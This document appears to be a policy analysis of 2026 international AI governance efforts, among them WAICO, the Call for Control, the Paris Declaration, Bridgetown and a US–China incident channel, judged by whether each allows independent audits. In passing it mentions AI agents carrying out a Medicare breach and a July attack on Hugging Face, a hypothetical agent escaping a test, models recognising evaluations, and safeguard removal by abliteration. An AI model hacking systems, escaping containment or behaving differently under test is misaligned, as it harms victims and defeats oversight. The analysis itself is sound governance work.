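On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Eight more countries soon joined. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

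WAICO's council will make decisions and its secretariat will carry them out. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither list includes testing companies' models, admitting inspectors or imposing penalties.

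WAICO's standards could still influence audits, because an auditor needs something to compare a system with. If members adopted a common standard for hospital software, for example, they might test American and European products against it. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape such standards together or adopt China's.

Joining WAICO has not stopped countries from working with Western governments. Three of its members, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also signed the next initiative.

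### 21 September: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway led this initiative. The list published by Finland's president names leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and others can still join. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the Finnish list.

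The Call makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and "sufficient access" for qualified independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

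The Call's text is milder than the demand for binding government oversight that Garekar (2026) describes in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Its request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which can drop tests they impose on themselves. It also does not define "sufficient access", so OpenAI could argue that the six days it gave METR were enough.

The only consequence in the document is the meeting of states in the third request. Even that would require someone to measure whether a model had crossed the threshold. If the institution had to rely on the developer's own report, the developer would in effect decide when the states met.

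### 23 September: the Security Council

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and used it to call a meeting of ministers. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for international security. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach at a press conference in New York.

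The United States and China could each veto any sanctions over AI. This meeting was only a briefing, so it committed nobody to anything, but it put the requests of several prominent people on record, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to proposing an international audit. He wanted systems for states to assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments, along with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making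 companies share full agent traces, records like the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR.

All three executives have an interest in the outcome. One international standard is cheaper to follow than thirty national ones, and a company with a large safety team can meet a demanding standard more easily than a small rival. Amodei has also urged developers to slow down until safety work catches up. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, so Anthropic would benefit from a way to verify that its competitors, including those in China, had slowed down too. Delangue called for wider use of open-source AI, which Hugging Face distributes.

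These interests are a reason to check the details of each proposal, but they do not make verification a bad idea. The companies' sincerity is better judged by whether they take part in slower work, such as UN discussions. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, says that technology companies call for governments to cooperate but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI.

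### 26 September: Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Four days earlier, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had called for a UN convention on AI.

A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, but leaves most of the detailed duties to later agreements. The usual example is the UN's 1992 climate convention, which set no binding targets for individual countries' emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added targets for rich countries in 1997, but the United States, which had joined the convention, never ratified the protocol. The most powerful states could similarly accept the principles of an AI convention but stay out of a later protocol that allowed inspections.

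Balakrishnan also suggested that the world may need a new institution, and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA as examples. The ITU agrees technical standards but has no inspectors to check that telephone companies follow them, while the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. Garekar quotes Balakrishnan as wanting an institution for "setting common technical standards", which is closer to the ITU's role. Balakrishnan also called for rigorous testing before deployment, but it is unclear from the quoted passages who would check the results.

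Balakrishnan reasoned that it is too late to ask for a halt, because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies stand to make. Shared rules are then the most a small country can realistically ask for. Singapore can also offer practical experience, having led two of the joint exercises by government AI institutes.

### 9 November: the Paris Declaration

Companies signed alongside governments in Paris. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or SpaceX. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron gave higher totals: 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

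The Declaration is the most detailed of the autumn's texts, and its three commitments would all help auditors. The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They promise to comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. They will also share information about serious incidents and explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

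Standardised findings would improve on the joint exercises, whose results did not show which model got which score. However, the Declaration lets the signatories withhold sensitive findings and does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

The clause on access is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives evaluators access on its own terms can keep those terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both do so, so this clause probably requires little more of them than they were already doing.

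Another clause goes further than most audit proposals by committing developers to have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the July attack. An auditor could test this commitment fairly easily by asking the company to shut down a running model and timing the shutdown.

The Declaration sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. That would give the Declaration some force, but a company could sign and then do very little. Requiring an audit report instead of a signature would work better.

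### 23 November: Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on member states to begin talks on an AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help implementing these measures.

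Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants member states to develop the framework within a year and to establish credible, independent oversight. Governments drafted the climate convention in about 15 months, so a year may be enough for a short text that leaves the difficult parts for later, but it is very unlikely to be enough to agree on inspection rights, trade-secret rules and a budget. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

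In a Call to Action, the summit asked governments, businesses and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. These pools would help an institute like Kenya's if evaluators could use them, since it has staff and a mandate but apparently no computers of its own for evaluation.

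### What the texts provide for

| Text | Standards | Access | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO agreement | Harmonises technical standards | Not a listed function | Not a listed function | None listed |
| Call for Control | Common standards, perhaps set by a new institution | "Sufficient access" for qualified evaluators | UN members should explore an institution that enables it | None |
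| Singapore's speech | A possible convention and a body for technical standards | Not specified | Testing before deployment, by an unnamed tester | None proposed |
| Paris Declaration | A common evaluation framework and national safety standards | Where appropriate, under existing arrangements | Independent evaluation, overseen by national authorities | None |
| Guterres's proposal at Bridgetown | Shared standards and approaches to testing | Not specified | Independent evaluation and oversight | None announced |

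The texts cover safety most extensively. The Call and the Paris Declaration both advocate outside evaluation of frontier models, and the Declaration lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the priority risks.

They say much less about protecting models from theft. Both use the word "security", but neither mentions stolen model weights. The Declaration does acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a method of removing a model's safeguards once somebody has its weights. This omission of theft is surprising, because governments should find it one of the easiest risks to agree on. Perhaps the signatories regard theft as a matter for each company and its own government.

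Neither document requires testing whether AI systems treat groups of people unequally, and Guterres's outline does not list such a test. When these initiatives mention fairness, they mostly mean fairness between countries. The Call warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and WAICO promises an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". A government could honour both and still run a welfare system biased against its own minorities.

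Bridgetown's demand for testing in local languages comes closer to a fairness audit but is still different. A brief published by the UN's scientific panel on the eve of the summit found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A local-language test would show whether a hospital's triage software works in Kiswahili, but not necessarily whether it works equally well for all Kiswahili speakers.

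Suppose that a tool detects 96% of emergencies among men and 84% among women, and that emergencies are equally common in both groups. Its overall detection rate is

(96% + 84%) / 2 = 90%.

An evaluator who tested the system in Kiswahili with a pass mark of 90% would approve it, although it misses four times as many women as men. To find the gap, the evaluator would have to record each patient's sex and compare the results for women and men. The two kinds of test overlap where ethnic groups speak different languages, since a system that fails in a minority's language also fails that minority.

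Testing capacity determines who can run tests, but not what those tests must cover. A country with new processors and trained staff might use them only to check whether AI systems help with cyberattacks.

The proposal most likely to bring the issue of unequal treatment into the negotiations is a common safety baseline grounded in international human rights law. That law prohibits discrimination, so the baseline could include a duty to measure it. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, ask the UN for this baseline in their joint article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). The two led the discussions on safe and secure AI at the UN's Global Dialogue in July.

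### Why the United States refuses global governance

Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the Security Council that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. President Trump had a commercial and strategic reason to resist. He was reluctant to add new guardrails when he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An international auditor would also spend much of its time on American companies, which have most of the leading models, and some of its staff might come from rival countries.

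Yet the same administration wants outside auditors at home. On 29 September, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what those auditors should check.

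These two positions are compatible. The United States objects to foreign control over audits more than to audits themselves. Its accord also includes Google, Meta and SpaceX, important developers that were missing from the published list for the international promise in Paris. But the accord is voluntary, and foreign governments cannot count on seeing the audit results. Germany or Australia, for example, could learn that an auditor had visited OpenAI but not what the auditor had found.

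Other governments will have less reason to demand their own audits if the American ones are good. But even if the American audits are superficial, companies will be able to cite them when a foreign regulator asks for access.

### What China wants from its own organisation

China supports international institutions for AI in principle. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. SESEC traces the organisation to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which emphasised respecting national sovereignty and developing AI as a global public good under the UN.

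The principle of sovereignty makes an international audit difficult because it suggests that each government should decide how to supervise AI on its territory. China used the same argument for years to keep American inspectors away from its accounting firms. An international organisation could respect that principle while offering training and common standards, but not while sending foreign examiners into Alibaba or DeepSeek.

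China also has commercial and historical motives. Members that train their engineers on Chinese open models may later buy Chinese services. Balakrishnan said in New York that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered "a century plus of humiliation" as a result, and is determined not to miss this one. A government with that view would probably distrust any limit its competitors proposed.

Even so, Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Call for Control makes the same demand. China could therefore agree to the principle quite easily, and the argument would be about who checks whether a country follows it.

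### Smaller states and the demand for a voice

Countries without frontier developers want protection from dangerous models, but they also fear that safety rules will keep them from catching up. Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A licence that only rich companies could afford would confirm that fear.

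Many of these countries have also not helped write the rules. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. In The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), a Bahamian minister asks for small island states to be included from the start, and warns that access to technology means little without the capacity to use and sustain it.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the most concrete demand. When asked in Bridgetown, she agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of the sale.

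The switch would help against a faulty model that Barbadian hospitals or ministries had bought. It would not stop an attack on the bank, because the attacking agent could be running on a server in California that Barbados had never paid for. OpenAI itself was running the agent behind the Medicare breach, so a switch in Canberra would not have stopped it. Small states need developers to be legally required to report such attacks quickly and pay for the damage. The Paris Declaration takes a small step towards this by recognising that national laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

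### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Separately, China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI, said after the September summit in Washington that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that either side would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release.

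The purpose is to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China might think the American government was attacking it and retaliate. A prompt and believable warning could prevent that.

No public document sets out how the warning would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said what counts as a reportable incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing, which Bessent had put on the agenda.

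The channel also depends on companies reporting incidents promptly, because a government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If it told Washington just as slowly, a Chinese victim might find the intruder before any warning arrived. For the channel to be of much use, both governments would need domestic rules that set companies a short deadline for reporting incidents.

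An alert is also very different from an audit, because the sender decides what to disclose and the receiver has no right to see logs or question anyone. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, and its rival would have no way to check. The exchange on testing could become more valuable, because each side would at least learn what the other looks for. But Bessent spoke of sharing practices, and sharing a particular model's test results would be a much larger step.

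Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be extremely hard to verify, because an observer who saw a missile launch could not tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres.

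### What the UN's scientific panel may do

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. The panel has 40 experts, and Bengio is one of its co-chairs. It reviews existing research to report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but does not prescribe policy.

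The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which can report rising emissions but cannot enter a power station to measure them. In September, after METR had published its findings, the AI panel published a brief describing the July attack on Hugging Face. The panel had no power to demand the transcripts, so if OpenAI had never admitted outside investigators, the brief would have had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to reveal.

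Auditing also differs from assessing evidence because an audit has to reach a finding about a named system or company, whereas the panel's reports cover the whole field. If the panel concluded from fifty studies that models often recognise when they are being tested, that would help an auditor plan an examination, but a regulator still would not know whether one company's newest model was safe to release.

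Even the panel's general findings may not reach negotiators. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that the scientists and the diplomats work separately, and they want a formal channel for bringing the panel's evidence into the Dialogue before the next meeting in May 2027.

The panel could gain more influence without becoming an auditor. It could publish a common definition of a serious incident, as Bengio has requested, or say which kinds of evidence justify a claim that a model is safe. Governments could then write those definitions into their own laws. Oweke says the panel and the Dialogue come up for review only in 2027 or 2028, when member states could "potentially give it more teeth", though the General Assembly can pass a new resolution on AI at any time. Oweke calls winning over Washington "an extremely uphill task".

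### The next meetings

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle some of the missing details of the incident channel. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027.

Britain is well placed to raise the subject. It signed the Paris Declaration and coordinates the network of government AI institutes. On 12 November it also agreed to work more closely with Norway, which co-led the Call for Control but does not belong to the network. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the two countries will explore sharing methods for testing and securing AI and look for ways to make their international initiatives reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations.

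The G20 has an advantage over the groups that met in Paris and Shanghai, because the United States, China and the European Union all belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep any proposal for an international auditor out of its conclusions.
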